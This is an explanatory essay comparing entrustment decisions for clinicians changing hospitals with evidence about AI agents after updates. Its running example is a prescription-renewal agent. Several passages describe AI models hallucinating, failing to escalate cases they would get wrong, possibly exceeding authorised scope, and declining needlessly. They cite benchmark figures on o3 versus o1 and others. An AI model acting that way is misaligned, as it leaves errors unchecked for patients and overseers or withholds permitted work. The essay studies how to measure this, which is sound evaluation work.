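# When evidence for unsupervised practice stops holding: clinicians in new settings and AI systems after updates

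## Entrustment, deference and validity evidence

Entrustment is a decision to let a person or a system do a defined task with a stated level of supervision, including none. The term comes from medical education, where teaching hospitals decide every day how much a doctor in training may do alone, and some educators now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) as well. The decision rests partly on evidence of skill and partly on evidence of deference, which means holding back from acting alone at the edge of one's competence or authority, by asking, abstaining, escalating or handing over. All this evidence comes from one person, or one version of one system, doing certain tasks in one place during one period. When a doctor changes hospitals or takes a year off, or a developer retrains an AI system or connects it to new tools, the old evidence may no longer support the decision.

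Suppose a training programme lets a second-year resident, a qualified doctor learning a specialty, run a medical ward at night while the attending physician, who has final responsibility, sleeps at home and can be reached by phone. The programme agreed to this because the resident's diagnoses and treatment plans had been sound for months and because she had judged well when to call. For example, she called about a patient whose blood pressure kept falling after two litres of fluid, but not about a routine potassium replacement. Suppose the same hospital also uses an AI agent, a language model that can take actions through connected software, to handle repeat prescription requests. At first a pharmacist approved every renewal. The agent now renews straightforward prescriptions without approval because, in tests, it referred the doubtful ones to the pharmacist.

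In both cases, competence and the relevance of the evidence can change independently. The resident's skill may fade while her file still covers the right person and job. Or she may keep all her skill but move to a hospital where her file poorly predicts what she will do at night, because she does not yet know whom to call.

### Units of work and levels of supervision

Medicine is too broad to entrust to a doctor as a whole, so educators divide it into smaller pieces. An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a unit of professional work that a programme can hand to someone once they have shown they can do it. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, a guide for curriculum planners, gives "Managing patients with cataract" as a worked example. Skill and judgement in cataract care are qualities of the trainee, whereas the EPA is the work that requires them. The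 work must also make a real contribution to care, which the guide describes as work that "does not have to be checked again". If a supervisor always reviews a student's list of possible diagnoses before anyone acts on it, making the list is a good exercise, but the supervisor has not entrusted the student with the work. The guide recommends eight sections for a full description, including the limits of the activity, the risks if it goes wrong, the sources of information for the entrustment decision and an expiry date, after which the entrustment lapses if the person has not practised.

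For each EPA the programme chooses a level of supervision. The usual scale has five.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Where the supervisor is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe | Doing the work |
| 2 | Act with direct supervision | In the room, able to take over |
| 3 | Act with indirect supervision | Outside the room, available within minutes or by telephone |
| 4 | Act without supervision | Not available at short notice; the trainee reports later the same day or the next |
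| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | Overseeing the service from a distance |

The resident's night shift is strictly at level 3, since she can phone the attending, but in practice it is close to level 4, because the attending will learn about most of her decisions only in the morning.

Supervisors make many entrustment decisions on the spot. A registrar might let a student take blood because the ward is busy and the patient has good veins, without setting a precedent. In a summative entrustment decision, which is more formal, a programme director or competency committee reviews evidence from many occasions and grants standing permission for future patients. This decision is a prediction. *Entrustable professional activities* (2024), a book chapter on confusions in the field, describes entrustment as a forward-looking decision rather than a report of past performance. Touchie, ten Cate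 and colleagues (2024), in *Validity theory applied to entrustment as an approach to assessment*, add that the judgement has shifted from whether a trainee can give competent care to whether she is ready to take responsibility for a patient's welfare.

### Why supervisors weigh the call for help

Kennedy and colleagues, in *Point-of-care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (2008), studied how supervisors judge that readiness. They observed 88 members of teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine for 216 hours, held brief interviews with 65 participants, and then conducted 36 long interviews using video vignettes. Supervisors weighed knowledge and skill, discernment of limitations, truthfulness, and conscientiousness. Only the first is the ability to do the task. The other three make sense because an attending who is in bed at three in the morning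 depends on the resident to recognize when a case is too difficult, to report examination findings honestly, and to have done the examination at all.

Kennedy and colleagues also found that supervisors judged trustworthiness partly from language cues, meaning how a trainee talked. This seems to be a weakness in the evidence, because a resident who presents her cases well may sound like someone who knows her limits whether or not she does. Observation and interviews can show which cues supervisors attend to, but not how well those cues predict whether a trainee will call for help in time.

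A later synthesis gives deference a name. ten Cate and Chen (2020), in *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, analysed 13 publications on what supervisors look for and arrived at five qualities:

- agency, a proactive attitude to the work, the team and one's own development
- reliability, or conscientious and predictable behaviour
- integrity, which covers truthfulness and putting the patient first
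- capability, the specific knowledge and skill for the task
- humility, which means recognising limits, asking for help and taking feedback

They also report that clinicians generally weigh more factors when they entrust than when they only assess, which doesn't affect the patient. Agency and humility are in tension. A supervisor wants a resident who acts without being pushed but also stops when necessary, and a resident can err either way by calling the supervisor too often or too rarely.

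Humility involves both recognising that one needs help and asking for it. A resident may not realise that she is lost, or she may realise it but not call because the attending was short with her last time. Whether she calls when she should therefore depends partly on her and partly on the people she would be calling.

In *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*, Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024) consider why humility should matter so much here when ordinary accounts of trust hardly mention it. They start from a general definition by Mayer and colleagues, who describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whom one cannot monitor or control, and trustworthiness as a combination of ability, benevolence and integrity. A clinical supervisor, by contrast, can still step in, but only if she knows that she should, so the trainee bears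 part of the responsibility for supervision.

### From trainees to AI systems

Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, proposed that educators in the health professions treat AI tools in a similar way. Educators would name a task, such as screening medical school applications or appraising the quality of written feedback, and judge the tool's trustworthiness for that task on ability (accuracy), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). They would then use an entrustment scale made for AI to set the tool's role. The three criteria are Mayer's and do not list humility separately, though the 2024 chapter treats it as the distinctive mark of a trustworthy trainee.

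Two other proposals build on this idea. *SCALES-AI*, a framework for emergency medicine education, adds equity as a fourth dimension and ranges from "not appropriate" to full autonomy for low-stakes tasks. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) rates the function a school delegates instead of the tool, and orders its levels by how much harm an unreviewed error would do. Its top level is decision support for higher-stakes judgements about learners, with a human still accountable, so it does not correspond to level 4 or 5 for a resident. All three proposals deal with teaching and assessment. Their vocabulary can be used to describe the prescription agent, but none of them provides a ready-made scale for rating it.

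Patil and colleagues also say where the comparison with a trainee fails. Unlike a trainee, they argue, an AI system does not learn from a supervisor's corrections and cannot be held morally accountable for its mistakes. They add that its performance "may regress without warning when a model is updated".

"The model" in that sentence is only one part of what a hospital uses. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data, which changes its weights. The scaffold is the software around a model, including prompts, memory, tools, permissions and control flow. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, whereas a model's name may refer to successive versions.

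### What deference looks like in an AI system, and how evaluators score it

Deference in an AI system takes several forms, and each calls for its own kind of test.

Abstaining means declining to answer. Evaluators score it with two numbers, coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and the error rate among those answers. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 4 of them wrong has 80% coverage and a 5% error rate. Either number alone is misleading, since a model can avoid all errors by answering nothing.

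An evaluator can test whether a model asks a clarifying question when it should by writing requests in pairs, one complete and one missing an essential detail such as the dose. The model gets credit for asking about the incomplete request and for carrying out the complete one without asking. If the test had only incomplete requests, a model that always asks would get full marks.

Escalating means passing a case to a human, as the prescription agent does. Suppose the hospital tests the agent on 200 requests, 40 of which pharmacists have marked as needing a human decision. The agent escalates 50 requests, including 36 of those 40, so it catches 90% and misses 4. It also escalates 14 of the 160 requests it could have handled, or about 9%. The hospital has to look at both figures, because an agent that escalated all 200 requests would miss none of the 40 but wouldn't save the pharmacists any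 work.

Staying within authorised scope is the hardest to test well. The evaluator logs every action and counts those outside the agent's permissions, but the count means little unless some tasks would be easier to finish by exceeding those permissions. A low count may also reflect the scaffold rather than the model. If the scaffold blocks access to a patient's psychiatric notes, the hospital can't learn from the test whether the model would open them without the block.

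These tests have one advantage over the evidence on the resident, because somebody has decided beforehand which cases call for help. On a real ward, it is hard to see when a resident should have called for help and didn't. The missed call is discovered in a morning review or after harm, if at all. But the evidence on the resident comes from real nights with real patients, not from a test. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a qualitative study, suggests that clinicians overseeing an agent at work may need to know its current state, the actions it has already taken, its intended next steps and its conditions for escalation.

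### One score and four inferences

Justifying a permission with a percentage, such as the agent's 90%, requires an argument from the number to the decision. Validity evidence is evidence that a measurement supports the particular interpretation or decision drawn from it. A validity argument is the chain of inferences from an observed performance to a decision, each with its own assumptions and evidence. The measurement theorist Michael Kane divided this chain into four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

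Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, work through the four using a checklist for lumbar puncture, the insertion of a needle into the lower back to draw spinal fluid. In their example, a physician rates first-year residents as they practise on a simulator, and the programme wants to know who is ready to try the procedure on a real patient under supervision. Suppose one resident scores 17 out of 20 (an illustrative figure).

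**Scoring.** Her score of 17 has to reflect what she did. The checklist items must matter for lumbar puncture in particular, rather than measure general neatness with instruments, and the rater must know how to use them. The checklist's developers had derived the items from a formal task analysis and expert consensus.

**Generalisation.** She should score about 17 again with another rater, on another attempt, or on a simulated patient of a different build. Several studies had found good agreement between raters. The number and variety of attempts matter just as much because, as Cook and Hatala note, performance on one task in health professions assessment does not predict performance on another.

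**Extrapolation** assumes that a simulator score of 17 reflects how someone will perform on a living patient, who may be frightened and may move. The evidence for this was thinner. More experienced residents scored higher, scores rose after training, and the checklist had picked up important errors in real punctures, but nobody had directly compared the same people's performance on the simulator and on the ward.

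**Decision.** A pass has to be a sound reason to let her try, and acting on it should leave residents and patients better off. There was little evidence for this beyond one study that had counted how many practice attempts residents needed to reach competence in simulation.

Cook and Hatala judge this good enough for a first attempt with a supervisor present. They then ask whether the same score on the same checklist could certify neurologists at the end of training to do lumbar punctures alone. They conclude that it could not, because certifying independent practice would need a wider range of simulated patients, a stronger link between simulated and real performance, and evidence that the pass mark separates competent doctors from incompetent ones. They therefore hold that validity belongs to a particular use of a score and that no instrument is "valid" in itself. *Advancing the assessment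 of clinical reasoning across the health professions* makes the same point about examinations. Evidence that a test can show whether medical students should pass a paediatrics clerkship would not justify using it to license paediatric residents for independent practice.

They also warn against relying on comparisons between novices and experts. In a review of 417 studies of simulation-based assessment, 306 made this comparison, and in 138 of those it was the only validity evidence. The comparison is weak evidence because experts differ from novices in many ways. A test meant to measure suturing would still separate senior doctors from students if it measured only sterile technique. Similarly, a newer AI model's higher score on a deference test is little evidence that the test measures deference.

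Touchie, Kinnear and colleagues apply Kane's four inferences to entrustment decisions, including the decision to let a trainee graduate to unsupervised practice. The fit is imperfect because, as Touchie (2024) points out in *I have a bee in my bonnet*, the usual estimates of reliability assume a stable attribute, while trainees are supposed to improve between observations. She suggests also testing whether a different committee, with the same data, would have entrusted the same person.

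Interpreting the prescription agent's 36 out of 40 requires the same inferences. Scoring depends on the pharmacists who marked the 40 requests, and on whether other pharmacists would have marked the same ones. The small number of requests limits generalisation. If the 40 are a random sample of such requests, 36 catches are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 77% to 96%. Extrapolation depends on whether the test requests resemble the ones that now arrive, with their misspellings and missing histories. For the decision, the hospital has to say how serious a miss is. The percentage doesn't measure this, since four missed requests for skin cream and four for a blood thinner both give 90%. Cook and Hatala would have the hospital state the intended decision, and the assumptions behind it, before it collects any scores.

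## How evidence for a permission stops applying

The hospital's figure of 36 out of 40 will always be true, because it describes how the prescription agent handled 40 particular requests during the test. But its value as evidence about the agent the hospital runs now can change. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) distinguishes a model's age from "claim currency", the extent to which a conclusion still has adequate support. A report that a named model scored 68% in September 2024 doesn't go out of date, but the general claim that language models score 68% may be false after the next release.

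### A record with five fields

We need an exact description of the evidence before we can tell which conclusions a change affects. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) treats each piece of evidence as a record with five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The paper is about AI benchmarks, but the fields fit a doctor's file just as well. The records for the resident and the prescription agent might look like this.

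| Field | The resident's file | The agent's test |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The doctor herself | One model snapshot with its prompt, tools and permissions |
| Population | Adults admitted to one medical ward at night | Repeat-prescription requests from the hospital's own clinics |
| Conditions | An attending on the phone, familiar nurses, the ward's records system | Full medication histories, a pharmacist on duty |
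| Outcome | Sound decisions and timely calls, as the attending judged them | Referral of the requests that pharmacists had marked |
| Period | Six months of night shifts | Two weeks in March, on the version then in use |

Reynolds treats a bare model, the same model connected to a database, and a document drafted by the model and corrected by a lawyer as three different objects, even if all three carry one product name. The population field gives a rule for which cases count, so "prescription requests" is too vague to compare with anything. The period field covers the version of the system as well as the dates.

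The permission has its own record, which describes the cases the hospital now wants to leave to the agent. Wherever the two records differ, somebody has to give a reason to think the difference doesn't matter. If the hospital opens the agent to its children's clinic, the population has changed, and the 36 catches are weak evidence about doses that depend on a child's weight. The rest of the work may still be usable. Reynolds holds that an update reopens only the inferences whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes, and that evaluators can often keep their task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about the unchanged parts. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar, still untested scheme in which each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on, so that changing a component cancels only the evidence that relies on it.

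A change to a system can remove the evidence for a permission without showing that the permission is unsafe. In an invented example, Reynolds describes a law firm trying out an AI system that drafts legal memos, which lawyers then review. The firm will accept the system for a given type of request only if it can be confident that fewer than 3% of the final memos have a serious defect. For requests about termination clauses, 1 of 200 memos is defective and the upper confidence bound is 2.35%, so the evidence supports the use. For requests about notice periods, 18 of 200 are defective and the lower bound is 5.9%, so the evidence rules it out. For a later build of the same system, the firm has no observations, and Reynolds marks the claim "unresolved". A hospital that has just accepted a new model version is usually in the same position. It has no sign that the agent has become unsafe, but it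 has lost its grounds for letting the agent work unsupervised. According to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a claim made at release can become outdated even if the system never fails a release-time test.

### Sound studies that do not add up

A permission usually rests on several studies. The developer tests the model, the hospital tests the agent, and perhaps a third group measures how well pharmacists correct the requests that reach them. Reynolds argues that every one of these studies can be sound while the conclusion that someone draws from all of them together is not. He writes the principle as

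Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are inferences, Warr means that the evidence is good enough for the intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference of C₁ followed by C₂.

Sometimes two studies give accurate results but miss a failure that neither tested for. In another of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research application. Suppose the application overlooks a controlling case on 20% of requests. One in five final memos would be seriously defective, but neither study would detect this, because the model didn't have to search for cases and the lawyers were counting only invented citations.

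Studies that do meet can also mislead. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft is defective, and Z whether the memo is still defective after review. The prediction that the firm needs is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over the possible values d of D

One study gives P(D | B), the chance that a draft is defective at a given system score, and the other gives P(Z | D), the chance that a defect survives review, averaged over all systems. The formula uses P(Z | D, B), the chance that a defect survives review at that score. The average is a safe substitute only if reviewers are equally likely to catch a defect whatever the system's score.

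In a hypothetical example, a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in 100 and a low-scoring system produces 30, and reviewers catch 36 of these 40 defects, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system predicts that 1 defective memo from the high-scoring system and 3 from the low-scoring system will get past review. But the reviewers might catch all 30 of the low-scoring system's defects because they are obvious fabrications, and only 6 of the high-scoring system's because they are omissions, which are harder to notice. In that case, 4 defective memos from the high-scoring system get through and none from the low-scoring system. The same problem could arise when the prescription agent is upgraded. If the new version makes fewer but subtler mistakes, the hospital's old figure for how many mistakes its pharmacists catch may no longer hold, even though the pharmacists work exactly as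 before.

One could object that Kane's account of validity, with its chain of scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision, already covers all this, and Reynolds largely agrees. He says he hasn't found a gap in the theory, and an argument that met Kane's standard of coherence and completeness would include the assumptions at each join. But he replies that Kane's warning about the weakest link applies only if the links form a chain. Different organisations produce the evidence about an AI system, and somebody assembles it later, so evaluators first have to check whether there is a chain. One way to check is to compare the records field by field. His reply seems right, though it makes the principle more a working procedure for Kane's theory than an addition to it. Nobody has yet shown that the procedure improves decisions, and Reynolds calls for trials that compare evaluators' decisions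 with and without it.

A hospital that doubts whether the developer's benchmark predicts errors at that hospital can also sample its own requests and count the errors that remain after pharmacist review. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local study supports the permission directly, without showing whether the benchmark predicted anything.

### Worse, misplaced or unidentified

Evidence for a permission can stop applying for three reasons. The clinician or AI system may have got worse. The situation may differ from the one in the test, even though the clinician or system is unchanged. Or nobody may be able to tell whether the current clinician or system is the one that was tested.

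Repeating the old test under the old conditions is the way to detect a decline in skill. If the resident comes back after a year away and misses a falling blood pressure that she used to catch in simulated cases, her skill has probably dropped. If she handles those cases as well as ever but struggles on a new ward, the old test won't show why, so her supervisors need to watch her with a sample of the new ward's patients and find out whether the trouble lies in unfamiliar illnesses or in not knowing whom to phone. Practice helps with lost skill, but a doctor who doesn't know the local arrangements may need only an introduction and a list of phone numbers.

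When a test is repeated, the total score can stay the same even though individual results change. Reynolds reports figures from Zhang and colleagues, who compared models' scores on benchmark questions with and without irrelevant text added. Across 32 comparisons, the average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average. Similarly, the prescription agent might again catch 36 of 40 requests, but a different 36, with all four misses now involving blood thinners. The hospital would notice this only if it had kept the result for each request.

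A hospital can usually be sure that a doctor is the person her record describes, although her logbook may not show which parts of a procedure her supervisor did. Identity is a serious problem with a model rented from a provider, because the model may have changed since it was tested. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same dated name a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts again, with 5,400 calls each time, and found that nine measures of bias, taken together, had changed (p = 0.005). For example, the preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A third run five weeks later showed no detectable difference from the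 second, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't account for the whole change.

None of the nine changes is secure on its own under Facchini's stricter analysis, which allows for the small number of founder names. The outputs also can't show whether the provider changed how it served the same model or put another model behind the name. The 2025 calls didn't log which model had replied, so even the starting point is uncertain. Facchini measured bias, not deference, but a hospital that relied on last year's referral test would face the same uncertainty. Facchini also found the preference for elite universities in all 16 runs, across old and new models from five providers, so the bias persisted even though the measurement of its size in any one model went out of date.

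A record made at the time of the test settles which system was tested, if it gives the exact version, the prompt, the tools and settings, and the version identifier returned with each answer. Evaluators often don't keep such a record. Only 7 of the 40 studies that Iacono examined named a precise model version, though he picked the studies by hand and the share may not hold for the field. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. At least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing in 96.5% of these groups. One model could also appear under several names, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". If no one can tell which system was tested, the hospital can test its current system and base a new permission on that, but new tests won't show which system the old result came from.

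### Why deference needs its own evidence

Suppose the hospital knows exactly what has changed, and the change is an improvement. The new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, so it may seem obvious that the old model's permission should pass to it. But a mistake goes out unchecked only if the system doesn't refer the case to a human. The rate of such unassisted errors is

P(wrong) × (1 − P(defers | wrong))

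P(wrong) is the share of cases that the system would get wrong if it acted alone, and P(defers | wrong) is the share of those cases that it hands over. The share of all cases that the system acts on and gets wrong is therefore P(wrong) × (1 − P(defers | wrong)), which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls generalized risk.

An updated AI agent can be more accurate than its predecessor but less safe to leave unsupervised. Suppose that in 1,000 requests, the old agent would be wrong on 100 and refers 80 of those to a pharmacist. It makes 20 unassisted errors, a rate of 2%. Its successor would be wrong on only 60 but refers only half of them, so it makes 30 unassisted errors, or 3%. To match the old agent's rate, it would have to refer two-thirds of the cases it would get wrong. A resident can change in the same way if a year of experience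 makes her better at diagnosis but less inclined to call for help.

Something like this has happened with real models. OpenAI found that, on questions about people, its o3 model made more claims overall than the earlier o1, and so made both more accurate claims and more false ones. In OpenAI's table, which Willison (2025) reproduced, accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.59, while the hallucination rate, or how often the model made things up, rose from 0.16 to 0.33. If both figures are shares of all the questions, as their sums suggest, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 left 8%.

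The opposite can also happen. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an older model, o4-mini, answers 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, and a newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answers 22% correctly. Yet the older model gets 75% of the questions wrong and the newer one 26%, because the newer model declines to answer about half of them. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have kept the older model despite its much higher error rate.

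Some benchmarks measure both factors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines a hallucination rate as how often a model guesses wrong when it doesn't know the answer, which is 1 − P(defers | wrong). Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, says its index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. In the company's 2026 results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but an index of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 55% and an index of 33. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of questions and Gemini on about 22%. In a more recent table from the company, the model with the highest accuracy, Claude Fable 5.1 at 67%, is also within a point of the best index.

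These tests measure factual recall, and declining a quiz question isn't the same as sending a prescription to a pharmacist. Also, when a model declines, nobody sees the answer it would have given, so P(wrong) depends on an assumption about the missing answers. The hospital can avoid this by having the agent log, before each referral, the action it would have taken, and asking a pharmacist to mark those actions too.

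The formula also ignores needless deference. Declining a question can prevent an error, but it can also withhold a correct answer. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave factually correct answers equally often, 38.8% of the time, but Llama declined more questions and so hallucinated on 30% of questions, compared with Gemma's 59%. Three other models declined about half of all questions. That rate doesn't by itself prove they were too cautious, since they might have got most of those questions wrong. Needless deference is P(right) × P(defers | right), the share of cases that the system hands over although it would have handled them correctly.

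We can add needless referrals to the earlier example to show how the two drawbacks trade off. In this version, the old agent also refers 45 of the 900 requests it would have got right, and the successor refers 20 of its 940.

| Per 1,000 requests | Old agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Would be wrong | 100 | 60 |
| Referred, would have been wrong | 80 | 30 |
| Referred, would have been right | 45 | 20 |
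| Unassisted errors | 20 | 30 |
| Coverage (handled alone) | 87.5% | 95% |
| Error rate among those handled alone | 2.3% | 3.2% |

The new model sends pharmacists 75 fewer referrals but lets through 10 more errors. If pharmacists resolve every referral correctly, this trade-off is worthwhile only when an unassisted error is less than 7.5 times as bad as a referral. That might be true for skin cream but is unlikely to be true for a blood thinner. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces the trade-off between error and rejection to Chow, who described it in 1970, and notes that later methods usually cap the error rate and then maximize coverage. For a permission, the hospital would want to set a limit on errors and a minimum for coverage before it sees the new model's results.

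### Which change threatens which inference

One can use the five fields and Kane's four inferences to work out in advance what a change puts in doubt. Moving an AI system to a new site raises many of the same doubts as moving a doctor, but changing its weights has no close counterpart in medicine.

| Change | Fields that differ | Inference in doubt | What to ask about deference |
|---|---|---|---|
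| Place | Conditions, often population | Extrapolation from the old site to the new one | Does the performer know whom to call here, and can that person respond? |
| Specialty | Population and outcome | Extrapolation to new tasks, and scoring if the old criteria don't fit them | Does the performer recognise its limits in unfamiliar work? |
| Time | Period | Generalisation from past occasions to the present | Has the performer's sense of its own skill kept up with any change in that skill? |
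| Weights | Object | Generalisation from the old version's results to the new version | Does the model still refer the cases it would get wrong? |
| Scaffold | Object and conditions | Extrapolation from the tested set-up, and the decision if new tools make errors costlier | Does the system still refer cases that a new tool would let it finish alone? |
| Undisclosed change | Unknown | Every inference from the old result to the present system | Is this the system whose deference somebody tested? |

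Time affects evidence about people and software differently. A doctor may forget steadily during a year of leave, but a stored model's weights don't change. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that evidence about AI systems often loses its value abruptly, for example when a model or its users change, so the age of a test is a poor guide to whether it still applies.

Several changes can also happen at once. A doctor who switches hospitals may take up a new specialty after a gap between jobs, and a provider may release new weights in the same week that the hospital gives its agent a new tool. If the agent's referrals then fall from 50 in 200 to 20 in 200, the hospital can't tell which change was responsible. To find out, it could run the same requests through the new model without the tool and, if the provider still offers the old snapshot, through the old model with the tool.

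## Moving to a new hospital or specialty

A surgeon who changes hospitals keeps her training and manual skill but leaves behind the nurses, anaesthetists and ward doctors she worked with. How well her old results predict her new ones depends on how much those people contributed. Heart surgery is useful for studying this because hospitals record deaths reliably and some surgeons operate at several hospitals during the same months.

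### One surgeon at several hospitals

*The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) analysed the records of every patient who had coronary bypass surgery in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. In this operation, the surgeon grafts a length of vein or artery around a blockage in a vessel that feeds the heart. The data cover more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. Most of the surgeons were contractors, and in an average quarter about 30% of them operated at two or more hospitals. The rest of the surgical team usually worked for only one hospital.

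Surgeons who operate at more than one hospital in the same quarter make a better comparison than surgeons who change jobs. If more of a surgeon's patients die after she changes hospitals, the move may be to blame, but she has also grown older, gained experience and perhaps changed her technique. A surgeon who works at two hospitals in the same quarter has the same age, training and total experience at both, so a difference in her results must come from the hospitals, the patients, chance, or the way she and one of the hospitals work together.

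One surgeon in the data did 143 bypasses at his main hospital in 1995 and 74 at another. One patient died at the main hospital (0.7%) and five died at the other (6.8%). After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the rates were 0.7% and 3.6%. Huckman and Pisano chose him as a stark example. With so few deaths, chance could account for much of the gap, so their argument depends on the full data.

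For each operation, they modelled the patient's chance of dying in hospital using the number of bypasses the surgeon had done at that hospital in the previous quarter, the number done elsewhere, the patient's age and illnesses, and the recent death rates of the surgeon and the hospital. One standard deviation more operations at the same hospital (about 18 a quarter) was associated with a 0.33 percentage point lower risk of death, against a typical risk of 1.8%. One standard deviation more operations elsewhere (about 10 a quarter) was associated with a reduction of 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006), the later journal version, reaches the same conclusion and suggests that familiarity with a hospital's staff and equipment may explain it.

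The margin of error for operations elsewhere runs from a benefit per operation almost as large as that of local practice to a harm nearly as large, so we can't conclude that practice elsewhere doesn't help. A direct test of the difference between the two effects gives better evidence, because a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03). The difference became less certain (p = 0.13) when Huckman and Pisano adjusted for each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass work. They used that share to measure influence, because a surgeon who brings in many patients may get the best anaesthetists and nurses.

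The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a hospital may send more patients to a surgeon who does well there. Counting operations from the previous quarter reduces this problem, but a good match between surgeon and hospital could last for years and produce both high volume and low mortality. The data don't show whether surgeons gradually learned how a hospital works or suited it from the first day, and a newcomer can expect to improve with time only if learning is the explanation. Most of these surgeons were not newcomers, since those who divided their time between hospitals in one quarter usually did so in the next.

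In *Provider-hospital "fit" and patient outcomes*, Huesch (2011) used all 12,983 adult admissions in Massachusetts from 2002 to 2004 for bypass surgery alone to divide the variation in 16 outcomes among patients, surgeons, hospitals and specific surgeon-hospital pairings. The pairing had a small but meaningful influence on practices during the operation, where patients went after discharge and the medicines they went home with. Unmeasured patient and hospital factors accounted for almost all the variation in readmission and in death within 30 days or a year.

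These results conflict less than they seem to. In the Pennsylvania estimate, about 18 of every 1,000 patients die at a typical level of local practice and about 15 at the higher level. Those three deaths matter to a hospital, but the effect explains very little of the variation, since knowing a patient's group would hardly help predict whether that patient died. Huesch's sample was also only about a third as large, which makes a small effect on deaths harder to detect. Still, his results are a reason not to rely heavily on the Pennsylvania figure. A hospital that hires an established surgeon has good reason to expect that she will need to adjust how she works, but less reason to expect that more of her patients will die.

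### Colleagues who have worked together

If familiarity does matter, some of it may be familiarity with particular people. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, studied older Americans on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, who had a bypass or a stent (a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open). One doctor, the operator, performs the procedure, and other doctors care for the patient on the ward before and after it. For each patient, Chen counted how often the ward doctors had seen the same operator's patients during the previous two years.

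Hospitals might give the sickest or healthiest patients to doctors who know each other, which would bias the comparison. Chen therefore looked first at patients who came in through the emergency department, about 76,000 with stents and 14,000 with bypasses. Hospitals set physicians' rotas weeks ahead and can't predict when these patients will arrive, so which ward physicians a patient gets is largely luck. Among patients of the same operator, one standard deviation more shared experience lowered deaths within 30 days by 0.6 percentage points after a stent and 1.2 points after a bypass, reductions of 10% and 14%. A second analysis, which added patients who hadn't come through the emergency department and adjusted for lasting differences between individual doctors, gave reductions of 10% and 13%. Familiar teams also used fewer medical resources on several measures, so more intensive treatment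 probably doesn't explain the lower death rates.

Chen also interviewed nine doctors affiliated with Stanford or a nearby medical group. Those who performed procedures said that ward physicians who knew them were more likely to tell them about a complication straight away, whereas with other physicians they might discover it themselves days later. A ward physician who makes that call is showing deference, by recognising a problem that needs the operator and passing it on. Nine interviews can't establish that earlier calls caused the lower mortality, and insurance claims don't record who telephoned whom. But earlier calls are a plausible way for familiarity to save lives without anyone becoming more skilled.

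General experience was a poor substitute for knowing one's colleagues. For stent procedures, an operator would have needed about four standard deviations more experience than average before shared experience stopped making a difference. So evidence about a surgeon can weaken even if she stays at the same hospital. This could happen if half the ward physicians, including those who used to call her, leave in one summer.

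### Why good judgement about calling may stay behind

The resident who runs a medical ward at night has six months of sound decisions and timely calls on file. She now moves to a hospital across the city that treats similar patients. She knows as much medicine as before, but making timely calls also requires local knowledge.

At her old hospital, the clinician knew that the cardiology registrar answered calls after midnight and that the intensive care team would see a patient before anyone had decided on a transfer. At the new one, the cardiologist may be at home and the intensive care team may take calls only from an attending. She can recognise a dangerous heart rhythm at once and still lose twenty minutes finding someone to treat it.

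She also has to learn what counts as normal. One attending wants to hear about every patient who needs oxygen, while another expects residents to manage oxygen alone and call if it fails. Nurses on one ward start a standard treatment for low blood pressure themselves and tell the doctor afterwards, but nurses on the next ward wait for the doctor to order it. A resident who keeps her old threshold for calling may call too late, or so often that people stop taking her calls seriously.

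Asking for help may also be riskier for her. Her old attending had seen her handle a hundred patients, so a question at three in the morning did her reputation no harm. Her new attending hasn't seen her work, and the question may shape his first impression of her. *Approaching Training-Practice Gaps After the Transition* (ten Cate and Favier, 2022) describes how people who join a new team often feel like impostors and fear the moment when they can no longer hide their "incompetence", whatever their actual ability. A clinician who feels this way has a reason not to ask for help when she most needs it.

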